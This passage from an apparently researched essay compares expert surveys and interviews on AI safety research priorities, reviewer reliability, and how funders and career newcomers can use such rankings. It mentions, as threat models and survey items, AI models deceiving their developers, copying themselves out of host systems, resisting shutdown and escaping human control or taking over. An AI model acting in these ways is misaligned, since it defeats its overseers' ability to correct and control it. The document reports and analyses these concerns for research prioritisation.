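| Confidential computing (42.7) | Confidential computing (4.57) |
| Tamper-proof hardware for model weights (35.5) | Protecting model weights and encryption keys (4.50) |
| Provable prevention of specific actions (35.2) | Formal verification of AI systems (3.82) |
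| Threat models of AI attacking its host systems (29.1) | Stopping models from copying themselves out (4.00) |
| Analysis of how cyber capabilities affect society (13.2) | Quantifying cyber threats from advanced AI (4.25) |

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.77, which is high but only weak evidence of agreement, since about one in twenty pairs of unrelated six-item rankings would correlate that highly. O'Brien and colleagues also listed an area on tamper-proofing, with a mean importance of 3.57, that suits the hardware project about as well as the one in the table. Using it instead lowers the correlation to 0.43.

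### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Tests do well in every survey that lists them, but the surveys agree less than this suggests. O'Brien and colleagues write that their results corroborate the 2023 finding that such tests are among the most promising directions for research. Schuett and colleagues' respondents had agreed that companies should run the tests, not that research on them was promising. Someone can think companies should run the tests while believing that the tests already exist and need no more money.

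The interviews are better support, since five of the eight people who credited technical solutions with preventing a catastrophe had thorough safety tests in mind. Ajeya Cotra, for instance, hoped that tests on today's models would reveal a trend towards danger several generations in advance, giving developers time to improve their security and warn the government. Such testing is close to capability forecasting, which came first in O'Brien and colleagues' ranking.

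The national security practitioners surveyed by the Institute for Security and Technology rated testing the most effective of the measures they were shown. The share who rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 is published as 79 per cent in one place and 74 per cent in another. The higher figure may leave out people who were unsure. Several complained in their written answers that the US government cannot check AI systems independently before using them. They were therefore partly thinking of whether military software works as its seller promises, which is a different problem from whether a model could help somebody build a weapon.

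Summit attendees broadly agreed in their memos that current evaluation practices were necessary but insufficient. A respondent with that view could rank tests near the top in one survey and give all three choices in another to advocacy and policy. The rankings also leave out tests of whether AI can automate AI research. O'Brien and colleagues listed this area, but too few people rated it for it to get a rank.

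### Differences that come from the question

Confidential computing seems to rank 4th in one survey, 23rd in another and last on a third list, mostly because the rankings are based on different questions. When respondents rated importance alone, it came near the top in both surveys. Its importance ratings from the 2026 panel also varied unusually little, with a standard deviation of 0.52 on the original five-point scale, against an average of 0.89 across the 68 projects. Its rank fell in both surveys when the score included difficulty, but much further in the 2026 agenda. Irregular writes in its summary of the agenda that many of the most important priorities are also among the hardest to carry out.

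Surveys also differ on where technical work ranks. O'Brien and colleagues listed only technical work, so their survey can't show how it compares with policy. McLean's interviewees put technical solutions first when he asked what would have prevented a catastrophe, which is a question about total value. Summit attendees ranked technical research tenth when the organisers asked what needed significantly more, which is a question about marginal value, so the two answers need not conflict. The two years between the surveys may also explain some of the gap, because funding for technical research grew quickly in that time. But nobody asked similar people the same question at both dates, so the effects of date and wording can't be separated.

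The national security practitioners had less confidence in international coordination than in any other measure, with 44 per cent confident that it would work. But 61 per cent wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and their greatest diplomatic concern was the lack of international norms for military AI. They seem to have thought that coordination was badly needed but unlikely to succeed. A summit attendee could agree and still choose US-China relations as a field that needs more resources, if few people work on it and success would matter a great deal.

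Formal verification, which aims to prove mathematically that a system cannot behave in certain ways, is harder to explain in this way. A similar project in the security agenda ranked 10th of 68 for importance, while O'Brien and colleagues' respondents, who also rated importance, put formal verification 43rd of 76. The security project was narrower, since it aimed to prevent specific actions such as a model copying itself to outside systems, and narrow options often score better. But some of the gap probably comes from the participants' backgrounds, since 11 of the 14 people at the security workshop had a background in cybersecurity and AI, where proofs about software have a long history.

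### Interpretability, with six supporters and two opponents

Interpretability was the favourite research direction in McLean's interviews. A year later, the analysis of features and circuits, which many people regard as the core of interpretability, ranked 60th of 76. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that experts had lost faith in interpretability.

Part of the difference comes from the tractability question. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, told McLean that he would put it in the "big if true" category. Research with a small chance of a huge benefit can be well worth doing, but it should score low for tractability. Tractability can't explain the whole difference, because features and circuits also had a low average for importance, which respondents rated on the assumption that the research succeeded.

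The method of counting explains more of the disagreement. Six of the 17 interviewees named interpretability as the most promising direction, and two spoke against it. O'Brien and colleagues' raters were similarly split over features and circuits. Most considered the area important, but a minority considered it close to useless. Interpretability comes first when favourites are counted, because opponents can only fail to choose it, but a few very low ratings can lower its rank when ratings are averaged.

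So the surveys agree with each other, although the experts within each survey disagree. Evan Hubinger told McLean that the main danger to test for is a model that deceives its developers, and that only interpretability could reliably rule this out. Developers can adjust how they train a model to try to make deception rarer, but unless they can look inside the model, they don't know whether an adjustment helped or hurt. Cotra thought that tests of a model's outward behaviour could deliver up to 85 per cent of what was needed. She said interpretability might deliver all of it after a breakthrough, but there might not be time for one.

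### AI timelines

Cotra's argument depends on how soon dangerous AI arrives, and the summit survey has the best evidence that AI timelines affect priorities. Its organisers defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that could do more than 90 per cent of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median attendee thought there was a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2033.

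Attendees whose date was 2032 or earlier leaned towards more resources for preventing misaligned AI takeover, while those with later dates leaned substantially towards fewer. The overall average of −0.14, which suggests mild indifference, describes neither group well. For example, if 25 of the 59 attendees had the earlier dates and averaged +0.3, the other 34 would have averaged about −0.46.

Urgency could explain this. If AGI is six years away, it will depend on alignment research funded now. If it is fifteen years away, much of the work can wait for larger budgets and better tools, and money spent today might do more good by helping to prevent an authoritarian government from using AI to entrench itself in the meantime. Alternatively, people with short timelines may be more worried about AI in general. The data give this only modest support. The correlation between attendees' timelines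 and their estimates of existential risk was −0.25, so either one accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in the other. The groups are small, though, and the organisers published no test of the difference between them.

Timelines explain much less of the difference between communities. The national security practitioners' median forecast for AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in every domain was 2032, close to the summit attendees' 2033. Yet most of the practitioners put the chance that AI drives humanity extinct within 50 years below 1 per cent, while the summit attendees gave a median of 25 per cent for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100.

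Some of this gap comes from which outcome people were estimating. One attendee put extinction alone below 10 per cent but thought disempowerment much more likely. The practitioners' median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33 per cent, though the middle half of their answers ran from 15 to 75 per cent. They apparently believed that humanity usually survives losing control of an AI system, which many people at the summit would doubt.

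### Threat models and plans for success

McLean's interviewees had different threat models, or accounts of how the harm would happen. Seven accepted, at least to some degree, the standard one, in which AI systems with the wrong goals take over. Two explicitly rejected it. Others worried more about instability, extreme inequality or the slow erosion of human institutions. McLean warns against treating these counts as votes, because not every subject came up in every interview.

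Differences like these can lead experts to opposite conclusions about the same intervention. Nora Belrose's main fear was that AI would make the world drastically unequal, so she wanted to speed up open-source AI, which gives more people access to powerful models. She accepted that this increased the risk of misuse but did not think the danger of terrorism outweighed the benefits. Another interviewee saw misuse of open-source models as the existential threat. The same difference may explain why respondents disagreed about open-sourcing in Schuett and colleagues' survey.

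Interviewees were divided in the same way over proposals to pause AI development. Three wanted to slow development down. Ben Cottier, among others, stressed buying time because he was not optimistic about finding good alignment strategies quickly. Alex Turner would have preferred slower AI development but opposed the proposals for a pause, which he considered a panicked reaction to baseless threat models.

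People who fear the same thing can still disagree about how to avoid it. Eight interviewees mentioned technical solutions, seven stressed regulation, six stressed spreading a culture of safety among AI developers, and four wanted a better basic science of AI. Two others said they were unenthusiastic about regulation. One person suggested that if the first five or so AGI systems were well aligned, they could stop a sixth from seizing power, but Daniel Filan was sceptical. New effort may be best spent on the alignment teams at a few leading companies if the suggestion is right, but if it is wrong, somebody also has to restrain every later developer, which probably requires law.

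Holly Elmore disagreed with much of the field about who should act. She wanted to tell the public about the risks so that voters would press governments to respond, and she thought a lot of the field's behind-the-scenes work had done more harm than good. Her example was the role people in AI safety played in founding OpenAI and Anthropic.

Richard Ngo doubted the value of such plans altogether. He mostly avoided giving a theory of how better understanding would prevent a catastrophe, because scientific discoveries tend to help in ways that nobody predicted. Someone who shares this view could value basic research highly but be unable to honestly agree that $10 million would bring "measurable" progress on a named problem. This may partly explain why theory did poorly in O'Brien and colleagues' survey.

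### Familiarity with safety research

Most of these surveys went to people who already worked on AI safety or governance, but *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed a wider group. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Severin Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of whom had published papers at a leading conference, and 111 answered.

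In one survey, experts' beliefs formed two clusters. Experts in the first saw AI as a controllable tool. They thought that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off if they misbehave, and that warnings of catastrophe are generally overstated. Experts in the second saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives for self-preservation and control. Those in the first cluster also wanted AGI sooner and knew less about safety research.

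Many respondents did not know the field's basic terms. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Someone unfamiliar with this argument has less reason to expect an AI system to resist being turned off.

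The table gives mean agreement on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

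The gaps are large, but the means in the safety researchers' column probably come from only seven respondents, since every one is a multiple of one seventh. Most of the safety researchers in the sample, like Field himself, had taken part in the same fellowship in Cambridge.

Field suggests that communication about AI safety should begin by explaining its concepts, which assumes that learning about them makes people more concerned. People who were already worried going on to read about the concepts would produce the same correlation, and both probably happen. Safety researchers also knew slightly less about some standard topics in machine learning, so a sceptic could argue that they worry because they understand current systems less well.

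The two clusters also overlap more than their names suggest. Seventy-seven per cent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both. The two views are consistent, and someone who holds both would support safety research in general but give modest ratings to work on the most extreme scenarios.

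### Professional background and age

Experts also differ about how the AI industry will develop, which affects what governance can achieve. From April to June 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, surveyed its members and those of a network of foreign policy institutes, and received 362 responses. The survey asked for forecasts, not ratings of interventions.

*How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports experts' views on how many actors would be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035. Respondents moved a slider between two or three actors at one end and dozens at the other. Forty-six per cent expected the capability to be concentrated, 54 per cent expected it to spread, and only 10 per cent placed the slider near the middle.

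CFR suggests that this split reflects two views of how the technology will develop. Some experts expect progress to keep requiring ever more data and computing power, which few organisations can afford. Others expect breakthroughs that make advanced models smaller and cheaper. The first group has good reason to favour rules for a handful of companies, or an agreement between the United States and China. If the second group is right, such rules would soon fail to cover most developers, and it might be better to spend money on protecting hospitals and power grids from the models. Brandt and Segal add that some respondents may simply have understood "diffusion" differently.

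Younger respondents were more likely to expect concentration. Sixty-one per cent of those aged 35 to 49 did, compared with 53 per cent of those aged 50 to 64 and 32 per cent of those aged 65 or older. The oldest group was also the largest, so a younger panel would probably have reversed the overall result. But age accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variation in respondents' answers, and it may also be a proxy for other factors, such as how closely people follow the technology.

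These experts mostly agreed on governance. More than 80 per cent expected it to be fragmented in 2035, and just 5 per cent thought that domestic institutions were keeping pace with AI. Their most common answer to what could lead to a binding multilateral agreement was a deal between the United States and China. Both these experts and the national security practitioners, who gave international coordination a low rating, have backgrounds in foreign policy and security and doubted that governments would cooperate, while the summit's attendees, many of whom would like to bring cooperation about, chose it as a field that needs more support.

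### What months of argument changed

If experts disagree because they have not heard each other's arguments, discussion should bring their views closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in 2022 with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants included 80 experts on various existential risks and 89 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions. For about four months they made forecasts, explained their reasons and tried to persuade one another.

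Neither side persuaded the other much. At the end, the median expert on AI put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38 per cent. Excluding a few people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90 per cent of individual estimates from experts and superforecasters ranged from about one in a million to 37 per cent.

The institute then ran a more focused exercise, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Of the 22 participants, half were concerned about AI and half were sceptical. The concerned group were all experts in relevant fields, and the sceptics were mostly superforecasters. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe before 2100.

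| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The gap between the two groups' estimates shrank by about a fifth in percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its estimates. The ratio between them fell from 250:1 to about 170:1.

Participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds, and considered only those that events would settle by 2030. One of the best was whether independent testers would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The two groups expected that learning the answer would narrow their gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about one point. The institute attributed most of the disagreement to different expectations about the more distant future and different worldviews, and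 little of it to misunderstandings or short-term forecasts. Worldviews differed, for example, in how much evidence people demand before they accept a claim that something unprecedented will happen.

The two sides were much closer when estimating a broader risk, the chance that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics' median was 30 per cent and the concerned group's was 40 per cent. Many of the sceptics evidently thought that AI could go badly wrong, but expected this to take longer or to stop short of an existential catastrophe. For a funder, the difference in timing matters almost as much as a difference about the risk itself, because someone who expects most of the danger after 2100, rather than within a decade, can leave much of the work to people who will know more and have better tools.

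## What a funder or a new entrant can infer from a ranking

Nobody has yet checked an AI safety ranking against measured results. The closest evidence comes from other research, in which several reviewers score the same grant application, or experts predict which idea will work best before the ideas are tested.

### Agreement about the same proposal

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) relies on small groups of scientists to judge applications for medical research grants. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, replicated this process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications, and found no agreement about the applications' quality. An application's outcome seemed to depend more on its reviewers than on the proposed research.

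But all of those applications were good enough to win funding eventually, and reviewers' scores can be less reliable when they compare only strong applications. *Local versus global inter-rater reliability*, by Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, examined 72 applications to a biomedical programme, with three reviewers for each. It calculated the reliability of a single reviewer's score, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. This was about 0.4 across all 72 applications, but much lower, and sometimes zero, among only the best, because they differed too little for the scores to show it.

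Reviewers also agree more often on what to reject. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81 to 82 per cent of the poorer applications, but only 33 to 35 per cent of the top-scoring ones. This is partly because the top scores were close to the funding threshold, so a small difference of opinion could change the decision. If the same is true of AI safety rankings, a low rank from a reasonable number of raters is more informative than the difference between third and seventh place.

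Discussion can raise agreement within a panel without raising agreement between panels. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. Afterward, it rose to 0.67 within panels but was −0.05 between them. A funder or new entrant therefore can't tell from one workshop's consensus whether a second workshop would have reached the same one.

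*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a study very similar to AI safety surveys, had ten AI safety researchers score 135 proposals for experiments, with four researchers scoring each proposal. Before any discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores, after which they agreed with members of the other pair 49 per cent of the time. Agreement reached 68 per cent only for judgements in which a researcher reported strong confidence, which made up less than a fifth of the total.

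An AI model wrote these proposals, and each comparison was between answers to the same question, so the options were much more alike than interpretability and data-centre security. Baig and colleagues also compared proposals written for different questions. When they kept only confident judgements with a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale, agreement rose to 79 per cent. Surveyors could apply a similar filter by asking people how confident they are in each rating.

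### How many raters a ranking needs

*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review was between 0.18 and 0.29, depending on the funder. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* reports several similar figures, although one study that modelled the review process in more detail put the reliability at 0.80. In the Norwegian data, reviewers chosen for their expertise in an application's subject disagreed with each other about 15 per cent more than other reviewers did.

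Averaging helps, because individual quirks partly cancel out. If one score has reliability r, the average of k scores has reliability

kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

On this formula, the Norwegian funders would need between 8 and 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability.

A funder can use a panel's reliability to estimate how close its top-ranked option comes to the one that an unlimited number of similar experts would rank first. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) points out that if predicted and actual values follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.7, the option with the highest prediction delivers on average 70 per cent of the best option's advantage over an average one. The correlation between a panel's average scores and the scores that an unlimited number of similar experts would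 give is the square root of the reliability of the panel's average. The table combines the two results, using the Norwegian figures.

| Raters per option | Reliability of their average | Share of the best option's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18–0.29 | 42–54% |
| 3 | 0.40–0.55 | 63–74% |
| 5 | 0.52–0.67 | 72–82% |
| 16 | 0.78–0.87 | 88–93% |

Three raters would be far better than picking at random, which on average captures none of the advantage. But the figures in the last column are correct only if the experts' collective view is exactly right. If that view had a correlation of 0.5 with the truth, every figure would halve, and adding more raters could not raise any of them above 50 per cent.

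### Predictions that somebody checked

Collective views can be very accurate. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked academic experts and non-experts to forecast how hard people would work at a task under 15 different incentives. The experts' average forecast came close to the results and beat 96 per cent of individual forecasts. An expert's citations and academic rank did not predict accuracy, so a funder gains little by listening only to the most eminent. However, the experts were no better than non-experts at ranking the 15 treatments. In *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Otis reports that individual experts did only slightly better than chance at predicting which of two interventions would have the larger effect.

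Even averaging experts' judgements may not help much in AI research. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, showed 25 researchers pairs of ideas from published papers and asked which had worked better. Alignment was one of the five topics. Five people with relevant backgrounds judged each pair, and their majority was right for 22 of 45 pairs, or 48.9 per cent. Individual answers matched the majority 75 per cent of the time, only slightly more than the 69 per cent expected if all five had flipped coins. The sample is small, and Wen and colleagues describe the pairs as challenging, so experts could well do better on easier ones.

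People also judge ideas differently once someone has tried them. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, randomly assigned research ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent about 100 hours carrying them out. Six of the ideas were about safety. Reviewers had scored the ideas beforehand, and other reviewers scored the finished projects without knowing whether a person or an AI model had proposed each idea.

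| Average overall score, out of 10 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas from people | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Ideas from an AI model | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The order reversed, although the final gap was small enough to be due to chance. For individual ideas, scores before and after were mostly weakly correlated. Noise in the final scores, which came from four or five reviewers per project, must account for some of the weak correlation.

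Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) found that NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity. Such a study can follow only funded projects, so it has the same weakness as Pier and colleagues' sample.

This evidence applies only roughly to AI safety. Whole research areas probably differ more in value than applications to a single programme, which should make them easier to rank. But people who forecast experiments can learn from earlier results, while AI safety experts get almost no feedback on which work prevents catastrophes. I expect their collective view to be less accurate than that of DellaVigna and Pope's experts, but nobody can say by how much.

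### From a rank to a grant

Funders have left little public record of using these surveys. Neither Open Philanthropy, which commissioned the one by Rethink Priorities, nor Scott Alexander seems to have publicly described a decision that changed because of the results. The ranking by O'Brien and colleagues came out in May 2025, too late to have shaped Open Philanthropy's $40 million plan, which closed to applications in April. The plan included tests of whether models can hide dangerous behaviour, a subject that the survey's respondents also rated highly.

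A funder who wants to use a ranking should first find out what each area already receives. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) names funders and estimates staff numbers for many lines of work. It puts more than 500 people on adjusting models' behaviour through training, which most of the AI industry pays for, and between 10 and 50 on unlearning. These are quick estimates from public information. If returns are logarithmic, not knowing whether a field has 10 people or 50 makes the value of the next grant uncertain by a factor of five, which is slightly more than the full range of promise scores in O'Brien and colleagues' survey, where the highest was about 4.6 times the lowest.

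Suppose the funder knows that area E has an importance of 60 and current spending of $10 million, while area F has an importance of 80 and current spending of $20 million. As before, the value of the next million dollars is roughly importance divided by spending, so area E ranks first for marginal value.

| Added to E ($ million) | Value of the next million in E | Value of the next million in F |
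|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 3 | 4 |
| 20 | 2 | 4 |

E stops being the best choice after $5 million. A funder with $12 million should give E the first $5 million, then split the rest by giving $3 million to E and $4 million to F. Giving all $12 million to E would do only about 5 per cent less good, but the loss is much larger when several funders follow the same ranking. If four of them each give $5 million to E, its next million would do half as much good as F's. A funder should therefore ask what others are planning before it gives.

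Some gaps are likely to last. O'Brien and colleagues note that developers may have an incentive to understate what their models can do if regulations depend on it, so developers may spend too little on looking for hidden capabilities. By contrast, they have a clear commercial reason to pay for training that makes models behave well.

The example also assumes that good projects are waiting for money. If the teams in E can hire only enough people to use $3 million this year, the funder should turn to F after $3 million, or pay to remove whatever is limiting hiring in E. Two areas that rank near the top in O'Brien and colleagues' survey also need quite different grants. One respondent thought money for capability forecasting would do the most good by giving independent and academic researchers access to cutting-edge models, while several wanted better automation and tools for research on evaluation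 methods.

Finally, the funder has to choose between applicants, and the evidence on agreement applies directly to that choice. Two or three reviewers can probably identify the weak proposals. Erosheva and colleagues suggest separating the task of rating every application from the task of comparing the best ones, and a funder could save most of its reviewers for the comparison.

### When experts are split

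A funder facing two camps can fund the option with the higher average, split its money between the camps, or pay for research that might settle the dispute. Suppose it has $10 million, considers the camps equally credible, and must choose between projects X and Y.

| | Good done if camp 1 is right | Good done if camp 2 is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each million spent on X | 10 | 0 | 5 |
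| Each million spent on Y | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| $10 million to X | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| $5 million to each | 60 | 30 | 45 |
| $1 million study, then $9 million to the better project | 90 | 54 | 72 |

If each extra million does as much good as the one before, funding only X is better than dividing the money. Dividing it reduces the risk of achieving nothing, but a funder among many already gets some of that protection from other people's grants.

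Diminishing returns can make it better to divide the money. If the second $5 million in either project does half as much good as the first, giving everything to X averages 37.5 units, while dividing the money still averages 45. But dividing is a bad idea when the projects work against each other. A funder who paid one group to promote open-source AI and another to restrict it could spend the whole budget with no net effect.

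The study is the best of the three if it works. A funder should be willing to pay up to $3.75 million for a study that is certain to settle the dispute. A $1 million study is worth funding if it has more than about a 19 per cent chance of settling it, assuming that the funder gives the remaining $9 million to X if it doesn't.

Whether a study has that chance depends on what the camps disagree about. A $1 million pilot project could show a good deal about the tractability of verifiable AI architectures, which split O'Brien and colleagues' raters, but no pilot would settle whether AI is likely to cause an existential catastrophe. Months of organised argument on that question have barely moved either side. In disputes like that, a funder can realistically either back the intervention with the highest average rating or split the budget.

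### Choosing an area to work in

A field-wide ranking applies to the typical researcher or dollar. Someone choosing a career also needs to consider how well the work suits them, who could train them, whether there are jobs, and how long they will take to become useful. In the example below, area G ranks above area H, and the newcomer is planning for the next eight years.

| | Area G | Area H |
|---|---|---|
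| Value of a typical researcher's year | 10 | 6 |
| Adjustment for personal fit | × 0.8 | × 1.2 |
| Years of training | 3 | 1 |
| Working years left | 5 | 7 |
| Chance of finding a post | 30% | 50% |
| Expected value | 12 | 25.2 |

H is about twice as good for this person, though G is far better for the typical researcher. The gap narrows if the newcomer trains for the other area after failing to find a post. Starting with G is then worth about 22 and starting with H about 30. If trying H first goes badly, the newcomer loses only one year.

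The result also depends on how many useful years human researchers have left. According to Arb Research, leaders of three large AI companies gave dates between mid-2027 and 2035 for the full automation of AI research and development. If researchers had only four useful years left, H would be four and a half times as good as G, because G would use three of those years for training. Someone who thinks those dates are far too early has more reason to accept a long training period.

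A newcomer's own numbers will be guesses, but small projects can improve some of them. In a study by Si and colleagues, researchers needed about 100 hours to turn an idea into a small finished project. A newcomer could spend that long on a project in each of two areas, which would show them more about their own fit than any survey could. Arb Research also lists people working on each agenda and the main criticisms of it, which helps a newcomer find a possible mentor and ask them hard questions.

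A ranking can still be very useful to newcomers as a list of options, even if the order is wrong, because they can only weigh the options they know about. O'Brien and colleagues worry that new entrants drift towards the most visible laboratories and the prevailing kinds of research. One reader who was exploring AI governance wrote that the list of goals and the responses in the Rethink Priorities survey had made them appreciate how much there was to work on, and recommended the survey to other beginners.

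### How quickly rankings go out of date

O'Brien and colleagues published their ranking two months after collecting the last answers, and even then they warned that new challenges had appeared, including some from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Older surveys have had more time to go out of date.

| Survey | Answers from | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
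| Rethink Priorities | October–November 2022 | ChatGPT opened new opportunities to influence policy |
| Schuett and colleagues | April–May 2023 | EU and Californian laws require some of the practices |
| Scott Alexander | 2024 | There is much more money for each available researcher and grantmaker |
| O'Brien and colleagues | December 2024–March 2025 | AI models can propose and run machine learning experiments |
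| Summit on Existential Security | February 2026 | Coefficient Giving expected to nearly triple its funding during the year |

AI progress especially affects judgements of tractability. In June 2025, Wen and colleagues found that leading models did no better than chance at predicting which research idea would work, unless they were specially trained. In October 2026, Bansal and colleagues found that the best of five models correctly predicted 82 per cent of the time whether a change to a machine learning program would help or hurt. The tasks differed, so the two results don't measure the rate of progress, but models can now do a good part of the work that a grant for experiments used to pay people to do.

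AI helps with some kinds of safety research more than others. Baig and colleagues note that most efforts to automate research concern fields with clear measures of success, which much of AI safety lacks. When they asked models to predict which safety proposals researchers preferred, the best model was right 60 per cent of the time, against an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers. The same $10 million should therefore buy more research than it did in early 2025 in areas where a program can score each experiment, but the increase may be much smaller in areas that depend on arguments about future systems. A ranking from early 2025 probably understates that difference.

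Under the logarithmic rule, growth in funding changes the ranking only if some areas grow faster than others. If spending on every area had grown sixfold, every marginal value would have fallen to a sixth and the order would have stayed the same. But Coefficient Giving's $160 million for a single alignment organisation nearly equals its 2024 total for technical safety and related work, so some areas must have grown much faster than others. Judgements of importance don't depend on current budgets, so they should last longer than judgements about the next dollar.

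Researchers will soon have a chance to check the ranking from O'Brien and colleagues' survey. The two-year period in its $10 million question ends between December 2026 and March 2027, depending on when each person answered. Researchers could then find out how much money each area received and ask experts who haven't seen the ranking how far each area advanced. The comparison would be rough, since few areas will have received close to $10 million, but it would show whether the areas that respondents called tractable made more progress per dollar than the others.
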